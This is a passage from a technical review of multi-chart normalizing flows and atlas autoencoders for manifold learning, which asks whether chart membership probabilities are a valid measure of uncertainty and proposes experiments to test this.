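Each chart covers the point that the other leaves out. The charts overlap on the upper and lower halves of the circle, where a transition map converts coordinates from one chart to the other. On the upper half, the two angles are equal. On the lower half, the angle in chart B is 360° less than the angle in chart A, so the bottom of the circle is 270° in chart A and −90° in chart B.

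A single chart also gives wrong distances. On a circle of radius 1, the points at 1° and 359° are 0.035 apart along the circle. A model that uses only chart A can't cross the rightmost point, so the distance it gives is the long way round, 6.25.

### Density on a curved surface

A flow for a $d$-dimensional manifold in a $D$-dimensional space has three parts. A flow in $d$ dimensions reshapes the base distribution. Padding then adds $D-d$ zeros to each point, and a flow in $D$ dimensions bends the resulting flat sheet into a curved one. The Jacobian $J$ of the whole map has $D$ rows and $d$ columns. Only square matrices have determinants, so the usual change-of-variables formula doesn't apply. The density on the surface is instead

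$$q(x) = p(u)\,\det(J^\top J)^{-1/2} .$$

The square root of $\det(J^\top J)$ is the factor by which the map stretches lengths if $d = 1$, areas if $d = 2$ and volumes if $d = 3$. For a circle of radius 2, the map is $x = (2\cos u, 2\sin u)$. Its Jacobian is the column $(-2\sin u, 2\cos u)$, so $J^\top J = 4$ and the stretch is 2. If $u$ is uniform between 0 and $2\pi$, its density is 0.159, and dividing by the stretch gives a density on the circle of 0.080 per unit of length. Multiplying that by the circumference, 12.57, gives a total probability of 1.

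The formula applies only to points on the learned surface. To score any other point, the model undoes the last flow, drops the padded coordinates and computes the density at the resulting point on the surface. An input far from the surface can therefore get the same density as one that lies on it.

Training on this density alone can also go badly wrong. Suppose the data lie along the horizontal axis between −10 and 10, but the flow has learned the vertical axis. Every data point then projects to the origin, where the flow can raise its density without limit. The log-likelihood looks excellent even though the learned line meets the data at only one point. Brehmer and Cranmer recognized this problem in 2020 and proposed learning the surface first and the density on it afterwards. In 2021, Caterini and colleagues trained both together with a reconstruction penalty:

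$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log q(x) + \lambda\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2\bigr],$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the point on the surface to which $x$ projects. In the example, the squared distance averages 33. Yu and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ between 100 and 10,000, so learning the wrong axis would add at least 3,300 nats to the average loss.

### Training a mixture of charts

The model of Yu and colleagues is a mixture of $C$ such flows, one for each chart:

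$$q(x) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} q(c)\,q(x \mid c), \qquad q(c) = \frac{1}{C} .$$

Training needs a score for how well chart $c$ accounts for a point, which combines the density and the penalty:

$$\log \tilde{q}(x \mid c) = \log q(x \mid c) - \lambda\,\lVert x - \hat{x}_c \rVert^2 .$$

In an appendix to the paper, the penalty has a plus sign, which would reward bad reconstructions. The procedure adapts expectation maximization, the standard method for fitting mixtures.

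1. Divide the training points into $C$ clusters with K-means, which alternates between assigning each point to the nearest of $C$ centres and moving each centre to the average of its points.
2. Train each flow on its own cluster for a while.
3. In the E-step, compute the responsibility of each chart for each point, $r_c(x) = \tilde{q}(x \mid c) / \sum_k \tilde{q}(x \mid k)$.
4. In the M-step, take one gradient step to reduce $-\sum_i \sum_c r_c(x_i) \log \tilde{q}(x_i \mid c)$. Each chart ignores points for which its responsibility is below a threshold.
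5. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

K-means gives clusters that don't overlap, but a point near a border can have a responsibility of 0.6 for one chart and 0.4 for its neighbour, so both charts train on it and learn to cover the border. Maximizing the likelihood of the whole mixture directly gave similar results. Yu and colleagues prefer the two-step version because it produces the responsibilities, which they also use to combine the charts afterwards.

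The penalty strongly influences which chart gets a point. Suppose two charts give a point the same density, but the first reconstructs it perfectly and the second misses by 0.05. With $\lambda = 1{,}000$, the penalty is 2.5 nats, so the responsibilities are 0.92 and 0.08. If the second chart misses by 0.1, the penalty is 10 nats and its responsibility falls below 0.0001. Responsibilities sum to one over the charts even for a point that every chart reconstructs badly, which matters when interpreting them as uncertainty.

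The uniform weights keep every chart in use, since a chart with no points would waste its share of the model. For some data sets, Yu and colleagues also penalize batches with unequal average responsibilities. But uniform weights can bring the bridge back. Suppose there are two charts, and one cluster holds 90% of the data while another holds 10%. If each chart covers one cluster, the model gives the small cluster half of the probability, five times too much. To get the proportions right, one chart would have to cover the small cluster and part of the large one, with a bridge between them. Ten charts would avoid this, with nine in the large cluster and one in the small one. Learned weights would also avoid it, but some charts might then fall out of use.

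### How much the charts helped

Yu and colleagues compared the mixture with single flows that had the same total number of layers. On a sphere and a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut), the mixture had four charts, each a quarter as deep as the single flow, and the two models had the same number of parameters. They trained one version of the single flow in two stages, as Brehmer and Cranmer proposed, and another with the joint loss.

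Another experiment rotated one recorded pose of a dancer, taken from motion-capture data. Rotations about one fixed axis form a closed loop, because a full turn returns to the starting pose. If the axis can vary, the rotations form a three-dimensional manifold. The table gives the average loss or error over repeated training runs, where lower is better. "Distances" are the lengths of geodesics, the shortest paths along the surface.

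| Data and measure | Single flow, two stages | Single flow, joint loss | Several charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere, reconstruction loss | 0.00025 | 0.00008 | 0.000002 |
| Sphere, squared error of distances | 0.142 | 0.086 | 0.0003 |
| Torus, reconstruction loss | 0.030 | 0.027 | 0.00002 |
| Torus, squared error of distances | 9.74 | 10.5 | 0.24 |
| Pose, one axis, reconstruction loss | 0.055 | 0.011 | 0.0007 |
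| Pose, any axis, reconstruction loss | 3.76 | 3.50 | 0.004 |

The charts reconstructed points much better and got distances right where the single flows failed, but sample quality improved far less. Yu and colleagues measured sample quality with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the generated points would have to move to become real ones. On the sphere, it was 0.128 for the charts and 0.131 for the two-stage flow. The corresponding distances were 0.234 and 0.296 on the torus, and 2.47 and 2.87 for poses rotated about any axis. A single flow can therefore produce reasonable samples even when its overall shape is wrong.

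This is clearest for the poses rotated about one axis. Yu and colleagues placed five points evenly around the loop and measured the segments between neighbours, averaging over ten trained models.

| Model | Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Segment 3 | Segment 4 | Segment 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True length | 11.6 | 11.7 | 11.2 | 11.8 | 11.3 |
| Two charts | 11.6 | 11.7 | 11.2 | 11.9 | 11.3 |
| Single flow, two stages | 15.1 | 18.5 | 25.4 | 11.9 | 21.7 |
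| Single flow, joint loss | 18.4 | 25.3 | 11.2 | 15.2 | 21.7 |

The averages for the single flows are consistent with each model cutting the loop in exactly one place. The whole loop is 57.6 long, so a model with its cut in segment 1 would give that segment a length of 46.0, the distance the long way round. If one of the ten models has its cut there, the average is 15.0, close to the 15.1 of the two-stage flow. The two-stage flow's other averages fit cuts in segment 2 for two models, segment 3 for four, segment 4 for none and segment 5 for three, for a total of ten cuts, one per model. The averages for the flow with the joint loss also fit one cut per model.

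Shape does not explain the whole improvement. Two charts are enough to cover a sphere, but reconstruction kept improving as Yu and colleagues added charts while keeping the total number of layers the same. The loss fell from 0.0000070 with two charts to 0.0000012 with six. Smaller regions are flatter and probably easier to fit. However, the squared error of distances rose from 0.0002 to 0.0008, perhaps because a path has to cross more borders. On a part of the sphere that a single chart can cover, the Wasserstein distance was 0.054 for two charts and 0.056 for the two-stage flow.

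The advantage also shrinks with noise and dimension. When Yu and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to training points on the sphere, the charts had the worst samples of the three models and the worst reconstruction loss (0.00086, compared with 0.00035 for the two-stage flow). They still had the lowest error in distances, at 0.016 compared with 0.025. On the paper's highest-dimensional manifold, which has 12 dimensions in an 18-dimensional space, the charts cut the reconstruction loss from 0.264 to 0.115, but their samples were slightly worse than those of the two-stage flow. The features of an image classifier are noisy and have hundreds of dimensions, so these results may not carry over to them.

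### Other ways to choose a chart

Every model of this kind needs a way to determine which chart a point belongs to. Yu and colleagues use the densities and reconstruction errors, while other designs use a separate network, a clustering step or the encoders.

Kalatzis and colleagues train a neural network that takes the input and outputs a weight for each chart. Each chart splits its coordinates into $d$ that run along the surface and $D-d$ that point away from it. Training pushes the second group towards zero, which replaces a reconstruction penalty.

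The network makes the assignment flexible, but a density computed with its weights need not integrate to one. Suppose one chart spreads its probability evenly from 0 to 1 and another from 1 to 2. If the network gives all the weight at each point to the chart that covers it, the density is 1 everywhere from 0 to 2 and integrates to 2. With five charts, log densities could be too high by up to $\ln 5 \approx 1.6$ nats. To draw samples, Kalatzis and colleagues replace the network's weights with each chart's share of the training data, which avoids the problem.

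They also save computation by replacing the determinant with a term based on the trace of $J^\top J$, the sum of its diagonal entries, which gives a lower bound on the log density. The bound is exact if the chart stretches equally in all directions. If a two-dimensional chart stretches by 2 in one direction and by 0.5 in the other, areas don't change, but the bound is 0.75 nats below the true log density.

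Their largest test was to infer three parameters of simulated proton collisions from 40 measurements, which physicists expect to lie on a 14-dimensional manifold. Each model was scored by the log density its inference gave to the true parameters. The score was 0.55 for five charts, −1.71 for a two-stage single-chart flow and −3.94 for an ordinary flow in all 40 dimensions. A training method designed to improve inference raised the single-chart flow to 0.11. The five charts had 50 layers in total, while the other models had 35. The ordinary flow produced the most realistic samples, so the benefit of the five charts was in inference.

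*VQ-Flows*, by Sidheekh, Dock and colleagues (2022), fixes the charts before training any flow. An autoencoder compresses each input to a short vector and learns a set of centres among these vectors. Each point belongs to the charts of its $m$ nearest centres, so with $m = 2$ every point has two charts, which guarantees overlap. A single conditional flow, which takes the centre as an extra input, then models all the charts. Separating these steps makes the method easy to add to existing flows, but the chart borders can't move later if the flow fits a region badly.

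The remaining designs use variational autoencoders instead of flows, so they give a lower bound on the log-likelihood rather than an exact density. In 2024, Alberti and colleagues gave each chart its own encoder and decoder and assigned each point to the charts with the highest bounds. Coomans and colleagues argue that a chart that starts out worse at reconstruction can then get less weight, learn more slowly and fall further behind.

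Coomans and colleagues propose assigning points by their position in each chart's code space. In *Variational Atlas Autoencoders*, from October 2026, every chart has a standard Gaussian prior over its codes. If the encoder of chart $c$ gives an input a code with mean $\mu_j$ and variance $\sigma_j^2$ in dimension $j$, the chart's score is

$$s_c = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_j \left[\frac{\mu_j^2}{1+\sigma_j^2} + \ln(1+\sigma_j^2)\right].$$

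A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose two charts, each with one code dimension, place an input at 0.5 and 2, both with a variance of 0.1. The scores are −0.16 and −1.87, so the first chart gets a probability of 0.85. The chart that places the input nearer the centre gets the higher probability, regardless of how well either decoder reconstructs the input.

The evidence for this rule is mixed. The table compares the FID of images generated with each way of assigning points, using ten charts and an equal number of training steps for each dataset.

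| Images | Assigned by likelihood bound | Assigned by position of the code |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 11.80 | 12.62 |
| Clothing | 43.64 | 38.53 |
| Celebrity faces | 47.14 | 43.69 |

Assignment by the likelihood bound was better for digits and worse for the other two. Coomans and colleagues report that they could not get the original model of Alberti and colleagues, or an earlier chart autoencoder from 2019, to work on these images, because one or two charts ended up covering the whole dataset. Their own models strongly penalize using the charts unequally, and this penalty may do as much as the new rule to prevent that problem.

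The new model generated better images than a single autoencoder of the same size, but its reconstructions were slightly worse. For clothing, FID fell from 83.3 to 37.7 for generated images and rose from 31.3 to 32.8 for reconstructions. Yu and colleagues instead found a large gain in reconstruction and a small one in samples. A closed surface such as a sphere has no separate pieces, so a single flow's main error there is the cut. Images of clothing fall into separate groups, and a single autoencoder generates poor images from the codes between those groups.

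### What the charts cost

Kalatzis and colleagues found models with several charts consistently harder to optimize than ordinary flows, and Yu and colleagues report difficulties on strongly curved manifolds. On the sphere and torus, their charts took four to six times as long to train as the two-stage single flow, but about as long as the single flow with the joint loss. The designer also has to choose the number of charts. In their tuned models, Coomans and colleagues used 10 for digits and faces and 20 for clothing, and they left automatic selection to future work.

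Learned charts agree only approximately where they overlap, unlike the charts of a true atlas, which agree exactly. Yu and colleagues compared the reconstructions of every pair of charts at points where both had a responsibility above 0.1. On the sphere, the mean squared difference was 0.000012, about six times the model's average reconstruction loss. This is small for a sphere of radius 1, but it occurs at every border, and a chart can be arbitrarily wrong outside its own region.

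Averaging the charts, weighted by their responsibilities, reduces the error. Yu and colleagues tested this by following a path from a given point in a given direction. On the sphere, averaging gave an error of 0.010, compared with 0.139 when they used only the most responsible chart at each step. Coomans and colleagues instead look for places where two charts have equal responsibility and switch charts there. They check each of these places by converting its coordinates from one chart to the other and back, which should return the starting point, and they propose an optional extra round of training to reduce any mismatch.

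All these models also need the dimension $d$ to be set in advance. Yu and colleagues point to a 2023 method that can identify $d$ during training, but they didn't use it. The data may not have a single dimension, since Coomans and colleagues cite evidence that images lie near separate manifolds whose dimensions may differ.

If charts had different dimensions, their densities would have different units and could not be compared directly. Suppose a one-dimensional chart gives a point a density of 0.2 per metre and a two-dimensional chart gives it 0.2 per square metre. With equal reconstruction errors, each chart has a responsibility of 0.5. In centimetres, the same densities are 0.002 and 0.00002, so the first chart's responsibility rises to 0.99. Treating the reconstruction penalty as Gaussian noise with a properly normalized density would give both charts' densities the same units. Yu and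 colleagues can leave out the normalizing constant because all their charts have the same dimension, so it cancels.

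## What chart membership says about uncertainty

In a mixture of charts, a chart's responsibility for a point is the probability that the point belongs to that chart. Deep inside a region, one chart has nearly all the responsibility, while near a border two or more charts share it. Some shared points are uncertain, but sharing can also come from where the charts happen to lie. A lack of sharing doesn't imply certainty either, because a single chart may have all the responsibility for a point far from all the data.

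### Membership by Bayes' rule

Suppose the model generates a point by picking chart $c$ with probability $q(c)$ and then drawing $x$ from that chart's density $q(x \mid c)$. Bayes' rule gives the probability that chart $c$ produced a given $x$:

$$r_c(x) = \frac{q(c)\,q(x \mid c)}{\sum_k q(k)\,q(x \mid k)} .$$

If all charts have equal weight, $q(c)$ cancels and the responsibilities $r_c$ depend only on the densities. The entropy of the membership, $-\sum_c r_c \log_2 r_c$, is zero when one chart has all the responsibility and reaches its maximum, $\log_2 C$, when $C$ charts share it equally. The table shows the calculation at three points for two charts of equal weight.

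| Point | Density under chart 1 | Density under chart 2 | Membership in chart 1 | Entropy (bits) | Total density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside chart 1 | 0.20 | 0.0022 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| On the border | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Far from both | $10^{-12}$ | $10^{-15}$ | 0.999 | 0.01 | $5 \times 10^{-13}$ |

The first two points are equally common in the training data, although one has almost zero entropy and the other has the highest possible. The third point has the most decisive membership of the three, yet its density is about 200 billion times lower. Memberships sum to one for every input, just as a digit classifier's probabilities do for a picture of a shoe, so they only show how the charts compare with each other. Using membership therefore requires checking the total density first and ignoring the membership if the density is very low.

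The third point is typical of what happens far from the data. Suppose the two charts are Gaussians on a line, centred at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The log odds in favour of the right-hand chart are $4x$. The right-hand chart's membership is 0.9997 at its centre, $x = 2$. At $x = 12$, ten standard deviations further out, its membership is within about $10^{-21}$ of 1. Memberships therefore get closer to 0 or 1 as the point moves further from the data.

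A large number of dimensions also pushes memberships close to 0 or 1. If two charts fit a small colour image almost equally well, but one gives it a log density that is higher by 0.01 nats for each of the image's 3,072 values, the total difference is about 31 nats. The worse chart then has a membership of about $5 \times 10^{-14}$. Charts fitted to raw images would therefore give nearly every image a membership entropy close to zero, and tiny fitting errors could determine which chart an image is assigned to.

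An advantage of chart membership over density is that it does not depend on the choice of coordinates, provided every chart is an ordinary flow in the full space. A change of coordinates then multiplies all the chart densities at a point by the same factor, which cancels in Bayes' rule. The total density still depends on the coordinates, so checking it has the same problems as using any density threshold.

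### The reconstruction penalty as noise

Yu and colleagues subtract a reconstruction penalty, $\lambda$ times the squared error, from each chart's log density before computing responsibilities. This is equivalent to assuming that data points scatter around each chart's surface with Gaussian noise, because

$$e^{-\lambda \lVert x - \hat{x}_c \rVert^2} = e^{-\lVert x - \hat{x}_c \rVert^2 / (2\sigma^2)} \quad \text{when} \quad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{2\lambda} .$$

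They tried $\lambda$ values of 100, 1,000 and 10,000, which correspond to noise with standard deviations of 0.071, 0.022 and 0.007. On most of their datasets, they stopped training when the reconstruction error no longer improved. This procedure does not make the assumed noise match the real scatter of the data, and the memberships depend heavily on the assumed noise. Suppose two charts have the same density at a point's projection, and their reconstructions miss the point by 0.02 and 0.05. The first chart's membership is 0.55 when $\lambda$ is 100, 0.89 when it is 1,000 and almost exactly 1 when it is 10,000.

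The penalty matters for the density check too, because without it an input far from every surface can still have a high density. With $\lambda = 1{,}000$, the penalty lowers the log-density by 1,000 nats for an input at a distance of 1 from a chart's surface. The check should therefore compare the sum of the penalized densities over the charts with a threshold, and membership is worth reading only for inputs that pass.

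Yu and colleagues use the responsibilities only as weights for combining the charts' estimates, an approach they motivate as a Bayesian average over charts. They do not test whether a chart with a responsibility of 0.7 is the correct one 70% of the time. Such a test would be hard to define on a sphere, because no point has a true chart.

Averaging works only for quantities that all the charts express in the same terms. Sidheekh and colleagues suggest averaging a point's base coordinates over its charts as one way to give it a single code. In the earlier example of two charts on a circle, the bottom of the circle is at 270° in one chart and −90° in the other. With equal memberships, the average is 90°, which is the top of the circle in both charts. They also suggest using the most probable chart or drawing one at random, both of which are safer. Yu and colleagues avoid the problem by averaging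 the reconstructed points.

### When each chart has its own predictor

Responsibilities can also combine predictions. Suppose each chart has a predictor that gives the outcome $y$ a mean $\mu_c(x)$ and a variance $\sigma_c^2(x)$. If the model first picks a chart, then an input from that chart and then an outcome from that chart's predictor, the distribution of $y$ given $x$ is the average of the charts' predictions, weighted by membership. Its mean is $\bar\mu = \sum_c r_c\,\mu_c$, and its variance is

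$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x) = \sum_c r_c\,\sigma_c^2 + \sum_c r_c\,(\mu_c - \bar\mu)^2 .$$

The first term is the average variance, and the second is the variance of the charts' means. Suppose the predictors have means of 0 and 4 and each has a variance of 1.

| Membership | Mean | Average variance | Variance of the means | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 2.0 | 1 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
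| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.44 | 2.44 |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 0.004 | 1 | 0.02 | 1.02 |

The last row has the same membership as the point far from both charts. The formula therefore gives that point the smallest variance in the table, though neither predictor was trained on any examples near it. This calculation also needs a density check first.

The variance of the means can be aleatoric or epistemic, and the model can give the same numbers in both cases. Suppose the charts are two types of patient, $x$ is a blood test and $y$ is the response to a drug. If half the patients with this test result are of each type, and the drug does nothing for one type and raises some measurement by 4 for the other, then the variance of 5 is correct. All of it is aleatoric given only the blood test, because knowing the true distribution would not reduce it. Now suppose the charts are two overlapping pieces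 of one surface, and the true outcome in the overlap has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1. Both predictors are wrong, and the extra 4 is epistemic because it comes from errors that more data could remove.

Two predictors that have both learned the overlap will agree there. If both predict a mean of 3 with a variance of 1, the total variance is 1 whatever the memberships are. For class labels, entropy splits as it does for an ensemble, with charts as the members and responsibilities as their weights. The mutual information between the label and the chart can't exceed the membership entropy. It equals that entropy if the charts predict different labels with certainty, and it is zero if they predict the same label probabilities. Membership entropy is therefore only an upper limit on how much the choice of chart can affect the prediction, so the variance between charts, or the mutual information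 between label and chart, is a better score.

Charts can also agree about where a shared point lies. Yu and colleagues expect perfectly trained charts to give essentially the same reconstructions where they overlap, for example on a sphere. If two charts each have a responsibility of at least 0.1 for a point in the overlap, its membership entropy is at least 0.47 bits. Using entropy as an uncertainty score would mark that point as uncertain, even though both charts reconstruct it in essentially the same place.

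### Why the borders can be arbitrary

The sphere illustrates the main objection to reading chart membership as uncertainty. Charts may be no more than coordinate systems, and a point where two of them overlap can still be known exactly. For example, a town's position is no less certain because the town appears on two overlapping map sheets.

The data can't settle where the borders should go, even with unlimited examples. Let $p(x)$ be the true density. Take any set of membership functions $r_c(x)$ that sum to one at every point and give each of the $C$ charts an equal share of the data overall. Then define each chart's density as

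$$q(x \mid c) = C\,r_c(x)\,p(x) .$$

The average of these densities is exactly $p(x)$, and Bayes' rule gives back the memberships we started with. For example, two charts could divide a distribution down the middle, which makes the membership entropy zero everywhere. They could also both copy the whole distribution, which makes the entropy 1 bit everywhere. The total density and the likelihood are the same in both cases. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that potentially infinitely many of their models fit the data perfectly.

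A mixture of plain Gaussians doesn't have this freedom, because two different sets of Gaussians can't add up to the same density. The freedom comes from the flexibility of flows, which is also the reason for using them. Which of the equally good solutions training reaches depends on the architecture, the initial K-means clusters and the designer's settings.

Some designs make the designer's influence on membership entropy explicit. Sidheekh and colleagues set by hand the number $m$ of charts that each point belongs to. With $m = 1$, every membership is 1 and the entropy is zero everywhere. With $m = 2$, every point belongs to two charts, even in the middle of a region, and the entropy can be as high as 1 bit. They also report that some of their flows gave density to points outside their own region, so they had to sum over all the charts when computing test densities. This also changes the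 memberships, because a chart that was supposed to have no share of a point now has one. In a test on points along a helix, increasing the number of charts beyond a certain level did not significantly change the results, so performance would not identify a correct number of charts.

Coomans and colleagues divide each chart's score by a temperature, then use a softmax to turn the scores into memberships. They fixed the temperature at 1 for digits and clothing, and lowered it during training from 6 to 2 for faces and from 1 to 0.2 for a surface shaped like a doughnut with two holes. In the earlier example, where two charts had scores of −0.16 and −1.87, the first chart's membership is 0.85 at a temperature of 1, 0.70 at 2 and 0.9998 at 0.2. The training loss also has a term that pulls every image's memberships towards equal shares. Memberships read as probabilities therefore partly reflect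 the training settings.

Coomans and colleagues describe chart assignment as posterior inference, but their rule only approximates the model's posterior. Their preferred rule leaves out how well each chart reconstructs the image, which Bayes' rule would include. The lower bound they train on is still valid, because it holds for any way of assigning points. The rule may therefore be a good way to train charts, but it is a weak basis for treating the result as a calibrated probability.

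They also use shared points, where two charts tie, to mark where it should be safe to switch from one chart to the other in their model, a purpose unrelated to uncertainty.

### Charts that match real groups

Chart membership is more informative if the charts correspond to something outside the model, such as species or classes of object. A membership of 0.5 then means that an input could belong to either group, like a handwritten digit that looks halfway between a 4 and a 9.

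One way to get this correspondence is to use labels. FlowGMM, which Izmailov and colleagues proposed in 2020, is a single flow whose base distribution is a mixture of Gaussians, with one Gaussian for each class. It is not an atlas, since all the classes share one invertible map $f$, but it also has responsibilities. The Jacobian determinant is the same for every class, so it cancels. With equal class weights, what remains is

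$$r_c(x) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(f(x);\, m_c, S_c)}{\sum_k \mathcal{N}(f(x);\, m_k, S_k)},$$

where $m_c$ and $S_c$ are the mean and covariance of class $c$ in the base space. Training on labelled examples moves each class towards its own Gaussian, so membership in a Gaussian becomes the predicted probability of a class. Anyone with held-out labels can then check its calibration, as for any classifier.

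If FlowGMM fits well, the entropy of chart membership measures aleatoric uncertainty about the class. It stays high for an ambiguous digit no matter how many digits the model trains on. The entropy could take any value for an image of a shoe, so the model's total density is still needed to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty also uses one quantity for ambiguity and another for familiarity, but FlowGMM gets both from the same flow.

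The spacing of the Gaussians affects how decisive the memberships are. If two classes have means of −5 and 5 in one dimension and a standard deviation of 1, only base points between −0.22 and 0.22 have a membership between 0.1 and 0.9. With means of −1 and 1, the range is from −1.1 to 1.1. In both cases, a flow that matched the labelled data exactly would put the right share of ambiguous inputs in this range, but one that fits imperfectly may not, which is a good reason to measure calibration.

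Charts learned without labels sometimes correspond to classes. When Coomans and colleagues trained ten charts on handwritten digits, each chart typically covered one digit or a pair of related digits. With 20 charts on images of clothing, separate charts covered sandals, shoes with heels and bags without handles. The researchers also measured how often an image generated by one chart would be assigned to another. The links were strong between charts of 4s and 9s and very weak between charts of 2s and 0s, as one would expect if shared membership reflects real ambiguity.

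This evidence consists of generated images and a graph of links between charts. The paper doesn't report how often images in the same chart have the same label. On other data, the charts matched less useful distinctions. Charts of celebrity faces differed in lighting and background as well as facial features, so a face with a split membership might just have medium lighting. On the two-holed doughnut, four charts divided one connected surface that has no groups.

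Retraining could help show whether the regions follow real groups. If they do, a run with a different random start should produce the same regions. A uniform sphere, by contrast, has no preferred orientation, so any rotation of a good set of charts is just as good, and the borders may fall somewhere else each time. Yu and colleagues trained most of their models ten times, and Coomans and colleagues trained theirs three times, but both used the repeated runs to average performance measures. Neither paper compares the regions between runs.

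Comparing them takes some care because the numbering of charts is arbitrary. Chart 1 in one run may be chart 3 in the next. The probability that two points belong to the same chart,

$$s(x, x') = \sum_c r_c(x)\,r_c(x'),$$

doesn't depend on the numbering. If two digits have a value of 0.95 in one run and 0.10 in another, the border between them is an accident of training.

### Uncertain cluster boundaries

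*Scalable posterior uncertainty for density-based clustering* (Bariletto and Walker, 2026) avoids arbitrary charts by defining clusters through the density alone. It uses a standard definition, in which a cluster is a connected region where the density is above some level. Two models with the same density therefore have the same clusters, whatever parts they are built from. The clusters are uncertain because the density is not known exactly, and the paper estimates this uncertainty by perturbing a trained flow.

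1. Train a masked autoregressive flow on the $n$ data points.
2. Draw a new point $Y$ from the flow and take one small training step on it, as if it were a real observation. Step $k$ changes the weights by $\frac{\eta_0}{n+k-1}\nabla_\theta \log f_\theta(Y)$, where $f_\theta$ is the flow's density and $\eta_0$ sets the size of the steps.
3. Repeat this thousands of times. The steps average out to zero, so the weights wander without a systematic drift, and they settle down because the steps shrink.
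4. Run the whole procedure several hundred times from the same trained flow, which gives several hundred plausible densities.
5. Find the clusters of each density and record how often each pair of data points falls in the same one.

This procedure, called a martingale posterior, is based on the idea that uncertainty comes from unseen data. An infinite dataset would determine the density, so the method simulates the missing data many times and measures how much the result varies. With suitable predictions, it reproduces an ordinary Bayesian posterior.

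Bariletto and Walker first tried the method on 5,000 noisy points forming two concentric rings, with 1,000 resampled densities. The clusters matched the rings, and cluster assignments varied most for points near the boundary between them. They then took 5,000 training images and 1,000 new images of the digits 3 and 8, compressed each to 24 numbers, and clustered the images without labels. Most of the 500 resampled densities had two clusters, but a noticeable minority had only one. The least certain images included 3s with nearly closed loops and 8s with open ones.

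The third dataset contained 27,112 bone marrow cells, which biologists had sorted into 26 types. The trained flow grouped them into 14 clusters. Related immune cells, such as T cells and natural killer cells, tended to fall in the same cluster. The boundaries between several types of immature cell were uncertain, which seems sensible because those cells are at different points in a continuous process of development. The method also divided 8,677 neutrophils, which are a single cell type, into about seven groups, close to the six stages of maturation that biologists recognize. The match is encouraging, but the researchers interpreted the groups after seeing them.

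Unlike the uncertainty in responsibility, this kind of uncertainty can disappear as data accumulate. With the two Gaussians centred at −2 and 2, a point at 0.1 has responsibility 0.60 for the right-hand Gaussian. Unlimited data would not change that, because 40% of such points come from the other Gaussian. Under the density definition, a cluster could be a region with density above 0.1, with points in the valley joining the nearest cluster. As the data grow, every plausible density has two clusters and a border very close to 0, so the point at 0.1 eventually belongs to the right-hand cluster in all of them. Bariletto and Walker prove a general result: if the estimated density converges everywhere, sufficiently deep valleys separate the true clusters, and some further conditions hold, the method finds the right number of clusters and the right boundaries in the limit.

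Co-clustering probability is therefore a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which responsibility on its own is not. But its value depends on $\eta_0$. Suppose the model is a Gaussian with a known standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean, fitted to 100 points. The resampled means have a standard deviation of 0.1, the correct standard error, when $\eta_0 = 1$, but 0.2 when $\eta_0 = 2$. For a flow with many weights, nobody knows the right value of $\eta_0$. Bariletto and Walker start from the step size of the optimizer that trained the flow and adjust it to keep the calculation stable while still allowing meaningful variation. A poor choice may preserve the ranking of points but make a stated probability, such as 0.8 that two cells share a cluster, inaccurate.

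The paper also notes that if the trained flow is wrong, the resampled densities will gather around the wrong answer, however many there are. It leaves open whether the method's credible sets contain the truth as often as they should. For the digits, a 90% credible set did contain the grouping by true labels, but this is a single case, and such a set can include a great many groupings. Because clusters are defined by density, they also depend on the choice of coordinates. A change of coordinates can raise or lower the density in a valley, which can join two clusters or split one.

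### What has been tested, and a way to test the rest

The table separates results from proposals. "Untested" means that Yu, Sidheekh, Coomans and their colleagues do not report a test.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Averaging charts by responsibility gives better paths on known surfaces than using one chart at a time | Tested by Yu and colleagues |
| Charts can separate classes without labels | Shown with example images by Coomans and colleagues, without a measure of agreement |
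| Points between density clusters have uncertain membership | Shown on three datasets by Bariletto and Walker, without a test of coverage |
| Membership probabilities are calibrated | Untested |
| High membership entropy predicts errors | Untested |
| Variance between chart predictors improves prediction intervals | Follows from the formula if the model is right, but untested |
| Retraining gives the same regions | Untested |

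An experiment could test the last four claims together on two artificial datasets with known answers. In the first, the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, and the outcome changes smoothly across it, with known noise. In the second, the inputs form three overlapping groups whose outcomes follow different rules, and each input's probability of belonging to each group is known.

For each dataset, one would train ten chart models from different random starts, and repeat this for several chart counts and training set sizes. Each chart would have its own predictor, trained on the points that chart is responsible for. One would compare the results with a deep ensemble trained on the same data, using four measurements on held-out points.

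1. **Calibration.** On the grouped data, match each chart to the group it mostly covers. Among inputs with a membership of about 0.7, count how many come from the matching group. With 1,000 such inputs the standard error is 1.4 percentage points, so an error of five points would be obvious.
2. **Stability.** Compute $s(x, x')$ for many pairs of points in each run and correlate the values between runs.
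3. **Prediction of errors.** Compare points with about the same total density, and check whether those with a higher membership entropy have larger errors in the predicted mean. Do the same for the variance between charts and for the ensemble's disagreement.
4. **Response to data.** Check whether each score falls as the training set grows, as epistemic uncertainty should.

If the objection about arbitrary coordinates is right, the entropy of chart membership on the sphere will be high along borders that move from run to run, but errors will be no larger there than elsewhere. On the grouped data, the charts' regions should be stable when there are as many charts as groups, and the entropy should stay high where groups overlap, even with a very large training set. If some groups need more than one chart, they will also have internal borders, and the variance between charts should be small across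 these and large across the borders between groups.

A final test would use real images, such as the deliberately ambiguous digits from Mukhoti and colleagues' 2021 work. A chart model is worth the extra training if the variance or mutual information between its charts reveals mistakes that the total density and an ordinary classifier's entropy do not.
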